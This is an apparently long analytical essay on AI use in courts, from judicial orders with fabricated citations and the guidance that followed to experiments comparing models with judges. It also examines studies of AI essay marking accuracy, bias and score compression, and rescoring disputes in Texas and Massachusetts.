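Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate on 6 October 2025, listing the errors and asking about AI (Grassley, 2025). Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October in a letter to the director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which runs the judiciary's central services. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the docket. His chambers normally put every draft through several reviews, but someone had posted this one before any review took place. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

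Wingate also defended the word "clerical". He said he meant that his chambers had failed to confirm certain facts, not that the legal reasoning or result was wrong. He had removed the original order so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it in later cases. A conspicuous note marking the order as withdrawn would have dealt with that risk while leaving the record intact.

The explanation covers the first order much better than the corrected one. The letter does not mention *Cousins*, although Mississippi Today had questioned the citation about three months earlier. Either the normal review missed a nonexistent case in the corrected order, or the chambers skipped the review again when they had the strongest reason to do it.

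Under Wingate's new procedure, a second law clerk must independently review every draft before the judge sees it, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule is a good one because staff would have found that they could not print *Cousins*. But printing cases would not have exposed the invented plaintiffs, declarations or statutory phrases. To catch those, the second clerk also needs to compare the draft with the complaint, the filed declarations and the text of the law.

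It is also odd that Wingate gave his explanation to a senator, when the state, a party to the case, had asked for one in the summer. Judges are supposed to be independent of Congress, and a short note on the docket in July could have spared him from explaining his drafting to a committee chairman while the case was still pending.

### The appeal

The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. It also asked for a new judge, partly because Wingate's staff had used AI to write the flawed order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). At the hearing on 31 August 2026, the judges discovered that the corrected order still cited *Cousins*. One of them asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). That is very hard to establish, because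 the written reasons are usually the only evidence of why a judge decided a case a certain way.

On 22 October the panel vacated (cancelled) the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion criticises Wingate for the false parties, declarations, quotations and events in the first order and for the citation of *Cousins* in the second, treating them all as AI fabrications. Wingate had confirmed that his clerk used AI on the first order, but AI use on the second has not been established.

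Wingate's ruling also failed on the law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who want to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, so a judge has to work out everything the law covers before comparing the two. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Wingate thought the plaintiffs had done enough by identifying books and programmes that were "arguably on the chopping block". PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes the panel as also saying that he had got "the entire law of injunctive relief completely backwards".

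A judge can make legal errors like these without AI. Smith blurred the distinction between a judge's errors and AI's when he wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. The passage, which appears in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), reads as sarcasm, not a finding that AI wrote the legal analysis in the injunction.

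The legal errors alone could have justified vacating the injunction. Replacing the judge is much rarer, and the Fifth Circuit uses two tests to decide whether to do it. Under the first, the court considers whether the judge could put earlier views aside, whether a change would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work it would duplicate. Under the second, it considers whether an objective observer might doubt the judge's impartiality. The panel found that both tests supported a new judge. A clerk's unchecked draft looks more like carelessness than bias, but Wingate's later conduct looks worse because he hid the original from public view and, in Smith's words, "dug in his heels".

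Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph of the opinion. She agreed to cancel the injunction and replace the judge but did not join Smith's reasoning or his description of Wingate. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

Arrington writes that the state could enforce the law again, but an appeal ruling normally takes effect only after the time for seeking a rehearing has run out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban*, McKenna Raney, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said the law would take effect seven days after that deadline, or seven days after the court refused a petition. The law firm Dechert does not mention a petition in *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), from 4 December, though its account is short.

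### New Jersey, Oklahoma and Georgia

Neals withdrew the CorMedix ruling on 23 July 2025, the same day that Wingate replaced his order. Besides its invented quotations, the opinion misstated how some cases had ended, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. In his own letter to the Administrative Office, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers already had an unwritten policy against this, and the intern's law school also forbade it.

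Neals now has several levels of review and a written policy that bans clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and orders, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Writing the ban down helps because an intern can't claim to have misunderstood it. But the intern broke the earlier rule secretly, and a judge can't reliably tell whether a draft came from ChatGPT. The review is the better protection because it catches false quotations whether a person or an AI made them up. It also catches errors from research products that chambers may not think of as AI.

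According to Dechert, an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator from the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation that he had used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. A judge's own use of AI is arguably the most dangerous kind, because staff who review drafts before they reach the judge won't see an order the judge writes alone. Someone else in chambers would have to check the judge's own drafts.

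American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order for them to sign, and in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) the errors came from the lawyer who drafted it. After a divorce in Georgia, the wife asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of it. The judge refused in an order prepared by the husband's lawyer, which relied on two fictitious cases. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer did not address it and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were false. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected that AI had produced the false citations. It cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500.

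Judges who sign a lawyer's proposed order have the same duty to check what they sign as the Mississippi lawyers who signed briefs they had not read. An easy precaution is to require the lawyer to attach a copy of every case the order cites.

### What the parties got

CorMedix got the quickest correction. Neals withdrew the opinion a day after the company's lawyers wrote to him, and nobody had to appeal. The wife in Georgia had to win an appeal to get a fair hearing. In Mississippi the process took 15 months, and the teachers and parents who sued must now start again before a new judge. They may have lost the injunction on legal grounds anyway, but they had no part in drafting the order that the panel criticized.

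Of the people responsible in those three cases, only the Georgia lawyer paid a fine. Federal judges hold office for life. Impeachment is theoretically possible, but law professor Amy Schmitz suggested in a Washington Times report (2025) that publicity often works better. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the judiciary dismisses complaints that only dispute whether a ruling was correct. The complaint would have to concern something like a refusal to supervise staff or to correct a known fabrication.

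If officials could fine judges for errors in their opinions, they could also punish judges for unpopular decisions. That is a serious reason not to fine judges, even though it seems unfair that a lawyer can pay thousands of dollars for two fake cases while a judge pays nothing. The people affected mostly need a correct ruling, an explanation and a complete record, which judges can provide without risking their independence. Wingate could have left the original order on the docket, marked it as withdrawn and explained how the errors got there.

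### Official guidance

The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eight days after Wingate and Neals withdrew their rulings. The Administrative Office described it as general suggestions while a task force worked on more permanent policies. The senior judges of England and Wales first published guidance in December 2023 and revised it in October 2025. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published voluntary guidelines for courts in December 2025. In an earlier UNESCO survey of people working in justice systems in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had given them guidelines or training.

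| Guidance | Allows | Discourages | Forbids or rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interim guidance | Using and experimenting with AI tools, if the user independently verifies the output | Delegating decisions to AI; using it on novel legal questions without extreme caution | No outright ban on using AI in drafting |
| England and Wales | Summarising text, preparing presentations, writing emails and other administrative work | Legal research that the judge cannot verify independently; legal analysis | Putting private or confidential information into a public chatbot |
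| UNESCO | Assistance that a person oversees and can check | Using tools without evidence of benefit and accuracy | Letting AI replace the judge's decision |

Under the American approach, individual courts and judges write their own rules, so Neals can ban his staff from drafting with AI and Wingate can allow it. The English guidance is more specific about tasks, but the type of task does not reliably indicate the risk. By Wingate's account, his clerk used AI to compile information from the docket, which is similar to the summarising that the English guidance permits. Both documents include an instruction to verify the output, and following it would have prevented the errors.

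Christopher McNall, an English tax judge, gave an example of following the guidance in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), where he had to decide whether the tax authority should hand over certain documents. He disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers, treated the summaries as a first draft and checked them. He did not use it for legal research. He thought the dispute suited this approach because it was a narrow procedural question, with no hearing and no witness whose honesty he had to assess. His disclosure went further than the guidance required, since English judges do not generally have to reveal such preparatory work.

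### Asking a chatbot what words mean

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in Atlanta, has made the best-known argument for letting AI contribute to legal reasoning. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper whose insurance covered "landscaping" had installed a ground-level trampoline, and a child was injured on it. Courts often read an undefined word in its ordinary sense, but Newsom found that dictionaries did not settle whether installing the trampoline counted as landscaping. He asked ChatGPT, which answered that it did. The court decided the case on another ground, so the answer did not affect the outcome.

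Newsom argued in a separate opinion that language models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, so their answers may reflect how people use words. A chatbot is also much cheaper than a survey. He acknowledged that models hallucinate, that they learn little from people who rarely write online, and that lawyers might try different questions until they got the answer they wanted. When the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined Heather Hersh for her invented quotations, it used the definition of a hallucination from Newsom's opinion.

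A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the court considered whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The 30 answers varied in wording, but most described limiting someone's movement by physical force or a device. He found the variation reassuring because people also define things in slightly different ways.

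But 30 answers from three models are not equivalent to answers from 30 people, because the same bias in a model's training text can affect all of its answers. Repeating a question shows how much a model's output varies by chance. Rewording the question is a better test, because a judge who asks only one version cannot see whether the answer depends on the wording. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' interpretations depended heavily on the wording of the question, the choice of model and the method used to extract an answer.

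Newsom published his questions and the answers, so anyone can criticise them, but the parties had no chance to respond before the decision. That chance matters even more when a judge asks about facts. In 2024 a Dutch judge in Gelderland used ChatGPT to help estimate how long solar panels last, in a dispute between neighbours about compensation. Either neighbour could have brought evidence on the point if they had known the judge would ask. Judges who want to use a chatbot this way should send the parties the question and the answer before ruling, as they might with a dictionary definition that neither side had mentioned.

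### Experiments that compare models with judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a fictional appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges had decided the same case. The defendant was either more or less sympathetic, and the precedent either supported the conviction or pointed against it. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

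The judges' decisions depended on sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, and showed no detectable effect of precedent. GPT-4o, like law students before it, followed precedent and mostly ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran tried changing its instructions but could not make it behave like the judges.

The precedent was deliberately weak, so a judge could reasonably decline to follow it, and with 31 judges there were only about eight in each group. The results are therefore weak evidence that the model was the better judge. Posner and Saran suggested that good judging may involve knowing when to depart from a rule. The most uncomfortable result is that the judges' written reasons in the original experiment discussed law and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

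Posner and Saran tested a newer model in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), again using an experiment that other researchers had run on federal judges. The 61 judges had to decide which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. The gap is far larger than the margin of error on the judges' figure, which is about 13 percentage points either way. However, the researchers had written the problem to have a correct answer and supplied the facts, whereas trial judges spend much of their time deciding what the facts are.

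Real cases are a harder test. In 2024 Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the briefs in 37 cases that the Court had decided that term. Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27. Unikowsky often found its reasoning persuasive in the other ten, so he did not treat them all as mistakes. But skilled lawyers on both sides had written the briefs, so Claude did not have to find the relevant cases or work out the best arguments itself.

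None of these experiments tested judges working with AI, which is what the guidance allows. The nearest evidence concerns an older kind of software. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges were randomly shown or not shown a computer's risk assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing it did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions, and following the software alone would generally have produced worse ones. Language models may do better, but how a model scores by itself is weak evidence of how well a judge would rule when using it.

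### Whether a judge may delegate the reasoning

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh made the strongest case for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argued that people should judge an AI system by its output, as they do a human. In his view, society should be willing to let it decide cases if panels of experienced lawyers, in a blind comparison, found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Supporters can add that people wait years for a hearing in many courts, and that human judges are inconsistent and sometimes swayed by things they never mention.

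One objection to AI drafting concerns accountability. Parties can appeal against a judge's reasons, and in extreme cases a state can remove the judge. Supporters reply that the judge still signs the ruling and remains responsible for it. This reply is good if the judge has worked through the case, but much weaker if the judge has only read a fluent draft and found nothing obviously wrong, since automation bias makes that kind of reading unreliable.

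Relying on AI may also weaken judges' independence, which is a less familiar problem. A company can change its model at any time for reasons unrelated to justice, and the judges who use it may not notice. If thousands of judges rely on the same model, they may also share its mistakes. Human judges make different mistakes from one another, which gives an appeal court a chance to catch them. An appeal judge who consults the same model as the trial judge is more likely to repeat the trial judge's error.

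The right to reasons raises the hardest question, because a model can produce reasons in seconds. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the English Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had preferred one side's experts without explaining why. The court said that reasons show the losing side why it lost, and that having to give them concentrates the judge's mind. AI-drafted reasons might still show the losing side why it lost, if they are accurate, but they can't concentrate the mind of a judge who has not had to produce them. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify a result, fail, and change it. A language model can write a plausible opinion for either side, so a judge who uses one may never find out that their first view was wrong.

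Many judges would therefore allow AI only after the decision. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who has AI draft some rulings after deciding the case, told the *Wall Street Journal* he had used it in an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit mentioned the interview in a February 2026 opinion overturning one of his rulings. She warned against any perception that judges outsource legal judgement to machines, but conceded that he might have been discussing a different case.

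Rodriguez's defenders say she misread what he did. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) calls his use of AI wise and responsible. JetStream (2026), a company that sells AI security products, says he wrote his opinion before giving AI the same evidence and comparing the results. If so, he ran a useful experiment on the software and did not delegate the decision.

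Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on the same distinction in 2024. A judge in Cartagena had ruled that an insurer must cover an autistic child's treatment without charging the family fees, and his ruling included answers from ChatGPT. The Constitutional Court found no breach of the parties' rights because he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. The court also told the judiciary to produce guidelines.

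Whether the judge reached a decision before using AI is a sensible test, but the parties usually have only the judge's word for it. A judge could provide better evidence by writing a dated note of the result and the main reasons before opening the tool. The judge could also compare the AI draft with the note to see whether the software had added or dropped a reason.

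## How accurately AI marks student work

AI use is easier to study in marking than in courts, where outsiders rarely know what a judge thought before consulting an AI tool. Universities and exam boards keep large numbers of scripts that people marked without AI, so researchers can put the same scripts through software and compare the marks. The software does fairly well on short, constrained answers and noticeably worse on long essays, which human markers also find hard to mark consistently.

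### Scoring engines and chatbots

Testing companies were scoring essays by computer long before ChatGPT. Developers fit these older scoring engines to answers that people have already scored. Texas uses one for written answers in its state school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The state's education agency developed it using 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). An agency spokesperson told The Gatesville Messenger that the engine measures features such as spelling, sentence variation and text complexity, along with others linked to meaning. It combines them to predict the score a person would have given.

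A lecturer who marks with ChatGPT pastes in an essay and the marking criteria and asks for a mark. Nobody has trained the chatbot on that assignment, and it generates the mark in the same way as any other text. A chatbot takes much less work to set up than a system trained on the assignment, because nobody has to score thousands of scripts first. But it also means the lecturer usually has no measurement of how well the chatbot marks that assignment.

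The Texas system also sends human scorers at least a quarter of the responses to each question, including those the engine handles badly. Among these are responses it scores with low confidence and answers that are very short, off topic or in another language, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a service centre for Texas schools. A chatbot will usually mark such answers without referring them to a person.

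### Reliability and validity

A marking method is reliable if the same work gets the same mark each time, and valid if the mark measures what it is supposed to measure. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would agree on the scores, but the scores would be a poor measure of how well a child writes. They point out that, in an extreme case, an AI marker could be perfectly reliable because it was only measuring length.

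Chatbots are now quite consistent when they mark the same essay more than once. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study published in May 2026, had three models mark the same 100 psychology essays repeatedly over five days. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 98% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 84%. The researchers had set the models to minimise random variation, which users can't normally do in an ordinary chat window, so a lecturer using one might see more variation.

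Validity is much harder to establish, because an essay has no known true mark. Most studies use human examiners' marks as a substitute, so some of the apparent errors in AI marks are errors in the human marks.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that a teacher and two AI tools grade five essays from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Essay | Teacher | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
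| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Tool A and Tool B each have an exact agreement of 20%, meaning they give the same grade as the teacher on one essay in five. The mean difference, which is the tool's average grade minus the teacher's, is zero for Tool A and +0.8 for Tool B, so Tool A looks better.

Tool A gave every essay the average grade, so its marking is unbiased on average. But it marked the strongest student two grades too low and the weakest two grades too high, and the weakest student may not find out that they need help.

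Researchers on essay scoring often use a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which deals with this problem:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got grade $i$ from the teacher and grade $j$ from the tool, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the tool's grades were shuffled at random among the essays. Squaring the gap between the two grades makes an error of two grades count four times as much as an error of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

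Tool A's squared gaps add up to $4+1+0+1+4=10$. It gave every essay the same grade, so shuffling its grades would also give 10, and its kappa is 0. Tool B's squared gaps add up to 4, and shuffling its grades would give 20 on average, so its kappa is $1-4/20=0.8$. Tool B grades too generously, but it puts the essays in nearly the right order, and the teacher could remove most of the error by lowering every grade by one.

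The same AI grading results can look good or bad depending on how accuracy is measured. In *Grading exams using large language models* (2025), Jonas Flodén compared ChatGPT 3.5's grading of three master's-level exams with the teachers' grading. About 70% of the chatbot's total scores came within 10% of the teacher's, but it gave the same final grade as the teacher only 30% of the time. A company selling a marking tool could truthfully advertise the first figure, so a university should also ask for the second.

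### Compressed marks on university essays

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern close to Tool A's. The researchers selected 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words to cover a wide range of marks. They had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark the essays on seven criteria and combined the results into an overall mark.

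Each version of ChatGPT marked the essays under four prompting methods. In one, it got only the essay and the marking criteria. In another, it marked all the essays in one continuous conversation. The other two also gave it human marks to learn from, one with the marker's feedback and one without.

ChatGPT's mean marks were fairly close to the human markers' mean of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher, depending on the version and the prompting. The largest increases came when it marked essays in one continuous conversation, though Kay and colleagues could not establish why. ChatGPT may therefore give higher marks if a lecturer pastes in a whole class's essays one after another than if the lecturer starts a new chat for each. Giving it human marks and feedback improved the results modestly and inconsistently.

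ChatGPT tended to raise low marks and lower high ones, which the averages don't show. The researchers' statistical model predicts that it would add about 16 marks to an essay that a person had marked 50 and take about 13 from one marked 80, so both would end up with 66 or 67. ChatGPT's overall marks for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. The widest gap on any single criterion was 40 marks out of 100, for organisation. The headline of Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) omits the fact that the best essays tended to lose marks.

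ChatGPT is probably not responsible for all of this shift. Only one academic had marked each essay, and an essay that gets 80 from one marker has often been a little lucky. If two human markers' marks had a correlation of 0.6 and the same spread, the second marker would on average give about 74 to an essay that the first had marked 80, and about 56 to one that the first had marked 50. Human inconsistency could therefore account for about six marks at each end, less than half of the shift.

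OpRaise provides better evidence because it used more essays, newer models and human marks that the universities had moderated. Students at three universities volunteered 761 essays from real assessments. For each of three models, the researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the essays and kept the best prompt. They then combined the models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

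| University | Type of work | Same degree class | Average gap (marks) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Invigilated exams | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | Exams and coursework | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

An average gap of five marks matters because most British degree classes are only ten marks wide. If an essay is equally likely to fall anywhere within its class, moving its mark by five will put it in a different class half the time, which matches Nottingham's figures almost exactly.

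The researchers suspect that the universities' results differ because Cambridge's marks covered the narrowest range and Manchester Metropolitan's the widest, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. A narrow range makes it easier to match the class, since a tool that gives nearly everyone an upper second will often be right. But the range can't be the whole explanation, because kappa, which corrects for chance, was also highest at Cambridge. A university can't assume that accuracy measured somewhere else will apply to its own students.

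The marks from all three models varied less than the human marks, with between 47% and 82% of their spread. This is more convincing evidence of bunching than the Cardiff study's predictions for extreme essays, because inconsistent human marking would not normally make the models' marks bunch together. The researchers told the models what distribution of marks to expect and instructed them to avoid the bias, but it persisted.

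Stretching the AI marks until they have the right spread would fix this only if the software put the essays in the right order. Otherwise, it would make the errors bigger. The rank correlation between AI and human marks, which would be 1 if the two orders matched, was 0.65 at Cambridge but only 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan.

Companies have released newer models since these studies, and OpRaise's researchers think AI could soon perform well enough. But the two studies found compression in five models from three companies, so universities should expect it in newer models too until a test on their own essays shows otherwise.

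### Sensitivity to language

OpRaise also found that the AI marks rose slightly with an essay's length, sentence complexity, range of vocabulary and use of connecting words. The human marks for the same essays had almost no relationship with any of these features, so the models seem to have rewarded something that the examiners did not. This makes it harder to defend the pattern on the grounds that better students write longer and more varied essays.

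This could put students who write in a second language at a disadvantage, particularly if they use shorter sentences and a smaller vocabulary. The OpRaise team did not report marks by language background, but Kaixun Yang and colleagues examined the issue in *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (2025). They used GPT-4o on a collection of more than 25,000 school essays. GPT-4o could often infer from an essay whether English was the writer's first language. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

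The effect can also favour second-language writers. In 2012, Brent Bridgeman and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which makes the TOEFL English test, compared human scores with those from the company's older scoring engine. The scores were very similar for most groups, but the engine scored test-takers from mainland China higher than human markers did. A university that checked only whether AI marked international students down on average could miss this kind of error, as well as errors in both directions that cancelled out.

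Telling a chatbot who wrote an essay can also change its response. Researchers at Stanford gave four models 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds, then submitted them again with labels describing the writer. The models were more likely to correct grammar and "proper" English when the label said the writer was Hispanic or learning English, and commented more on argument and evidence when it said the writer was white, according to Fox News' *Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females*. The study covers feedback rather than marks, but it is still a good reason to remove names and personal details before giving an essay to a chatbot, although the software could still infer a student's first language from the writing.

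### How much human markers disagree

The best argument for AI marking is that human marking is also inconsistent. In 2018, Ofqual estimated how often candidates in England got the grade that a senior examiner's marks would have given them. The estimates ranged from 96% in a mathematics qualification to 52% in A-level English language and literature. Examiners almost never differed by more than one grade, but one grade can decide whether a candidate gets a university place.

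The kind of task explains much of the difference. Questions that give students more freedom produce a wider range of answers and are harder to mark consistently, according to Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*. AI marking seems to follow the same pattern. Kay and colleagues cite several studies in which AI and human marks agreed well on short texts, and one in which they agreed very poorly on doctoral work. OpRaise's kappa of 0.61 at Cambridge is close to what one would expect between two human markers of essays, but its results at the other two universities were lower.

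An AI marker can agree with a person as well as a second person would and still be unacceptable, because its errors may not cancel out over a degree. Suppose that a very good student submits 16 essays, and that human markers' errors vary randomly by about six marks per essay. Averaging the essays reduces the typical error to about one and a half marks ($6/\sqrt{16}$), because harsh and generous marking partly cancel out. If AI marks every very good essay five marks too low, the student's average will also be five marks too low.

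Adding another AI marker would not help much either. OpRaise's three models agreed more closely with one another than with the human markers, and combining their marks did not remove the compression.

The most favourable evidence on essays comes from No More Marking, a company that sells a service in which judges choose the better of two pieces of writing and a computer combines many such choices into a score for each piece. Daisy Christodoulou, its director of education, and Chris Wheadon, its chief executive, report that on children's creative writing, two people agree about 85% of the time and AI agrees with people 82–83% of the time.

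These figures come from a provider reporting on its own product, so independent researchers should check them. They also can't be compared with the share of essays that get the same degree class, because two judges choosing at random would agree half the time, and pairs with an obvious winner raise the rate further. An advantage of the method is that judges only choose the better of two essays and don't have to decide whether one is worth 72 or 78, so a tendency to avoid high and low marks matters much less.

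Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or reacting to bad handwriting. She also says she has not found a way to trick the AI judges into giving an undeserved top mark. Deliberately padded essays would be a good test, given what OpRaise found about length. The company usually has AI make 90% of the judgements and people 10%, so that people see every piece twice. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that the AI still struggles with unusual responses.

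### Basic tests in New Zealand

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) uses AI for a narrower task, marking tests of reading, writing and maths that students need to pass for the national school qualification. The Otago Daily Times reports that a paper for the secondary teachers' union quotes NZQA as claiming "an agreement range of 80+% with human markers". According to the paper, this is at least as good as the agreement between two human markers. The union opposes full automation of important assessments, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the software's accuracy.

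A figure for agreement between AI and human markers is hard to interpret without knowing whether agreement meant giving the same mark on a question or a mark within some range. On a test that students need to pass, an error on one answer from a student far above the pass mark doesn't change whether they pass. The most useful figures would therefore be how often AI and a person disagree about who passed, and how many students failed only because of the AI mark.

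AI marking helped NZQA reduce its human check markers from 100 in 2024 to 34, according to the union's paper. That saves money but leaves fewer people to notice if the software starts making mistakes. The education minister, Erica Stanford, wants NZQA to be able to use automated marking by 2028, even for assignments that teachers traditionally mark. In England, Ofqual's rules don't allow AI to be the only marker. The union argues that AI agrees with human markers much less on complex work, which is consistent with the university studies. Good results on basic literacy and numeracy tests are therefore a weak reason to extend AI marking to long assignments.

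### Rescoring in Texas

Texas schools asked the state to rescore 64,489 reading tests in 2026, up from 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in 2024, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). The state raised more than 13,300 scores, about 21% of those requested. People did all the rescoring. Computers had originally given 58% of the raised scores, and people had given the rest.

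Schools chose which tests to submit, so the 21% is not the error rate for all tests. A district pays $50 for each test whose score does not change, so it has a reason to submit only those it expects the state to raise. Suppose that 100 of a district's 10,000 scores are too low, an error rate of 1%. If its teachers submit 200 tests that include half of the errors, the state will raise 25% of the submitted scores. If they submitted all 10,000, it would raise only 1%.

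Results varied by district, as one would expect if they depended on which tests each district chose to submit. The state raised the scores on 34% of the more than 5,100 tests that Dallas submitted, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Scores rose on three out of four tests submitted by Somerset, near San Antonio. In Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, scores changed on 29% of the submitted tests from grades 3 to 8 but on only 8% of those from high-school English courses, based on figures in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026).

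Districts also had reasons other than suspected errors to submit tests for rescoring. STAAR results determine schools' A–F ratings, and years of bad ratings can lead the state to replace an elected school board. Northside, a district in San Antonio, used its own modelling to identify campuses for rescoring and submitted 60 tests from one campus. North East, another San Antonio district, submitted none after concluding that rescoring would not improve its scores or ratings. Dallas estimated that rescoring, including the automatic kind described below, helped five of its schools get a better rating.

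State data show that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written responses on the reading tests. This isn't an error rate, because nobody reread most of the responses, and schools had no reason to ask about scores that seemed too high. The state also automatically rescored extended responses for free when a test was one point short of the next performance level. This seems fair to students who just missed a level because of a scoring error, but it leaves errors in students' favour uncorrected.

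The 58% and 42% figures do not show whether computers or people score more accurately. People first scored at least a quarter of the responses. If they scored exactly a quarter, a response first scored by a person was about twice as likely as one first scored by a computer to have its score raised on review. But people get the responses that are difficult for the engine to score, which are probably harder for anyone to score. A higher score on review may also just mean that two people disagreed.

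To compare machine and human scoring properly, Texas would need to have people rescore a random sample of responses without seeing the first score. The closest evidence is *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's study of its own system. On a random sample of responses, the engine's scoring met the agency's accuracy criteria for every question. The engine did poorly on responses where its confidence was low, which supports sending those to people. An independent repeat of this study would be more useful than rescoring requests, however many there were.

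The largest correction to STAAR scores reported in 2026 involved fixed scoring rules, not the engine. The state uses these rules to score answers to questions that ask for a word, number or short phrase, and they were simple rules that anybody could have read. After reviewing them, the state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). That is about twice the number of scores that went up after schools' requests. An agency spokesperson gave the example of a student who writes "ferst" when the answer is "first".

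Full human scoring would cost Texas another $15 million to $20 million a year and require four to five times as many scorers, according to the agency. That is about $5 or $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took a reading test. Districts may have paid up to $2.6 million in fees for the 2026 rescoring requests that failed. Whether full human scoring would be worth the money depends on how many errors it would prevent, and the published rescoring figures can't show that.

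### The scoring fault in Massachusetts

In 2025, an AI system run by the contractor Cognia malfunctioned and gave the wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in Massachusetts's state tests, known as MCAS, NBC10 Boston reported. Teachers at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in July, when they compared their pupils' essays with the preliminary results and some scores made no sense. The state blamed a temporary technical problem and had the affected essays rescored.

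People were already giving a second reading to about 10% of the essays that the software scored. If they chose essays at random, they would have checked about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores. But 140 errors scattered across a whole state can look like ordinary disagreement between markers, especially if each reader sees only a few. The teachers in Lowell knew the children and could see a whole class's scores together. A state could look for the same pattern by comparing AI and human scores school by school before releasing results.

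## What a marker owes the student

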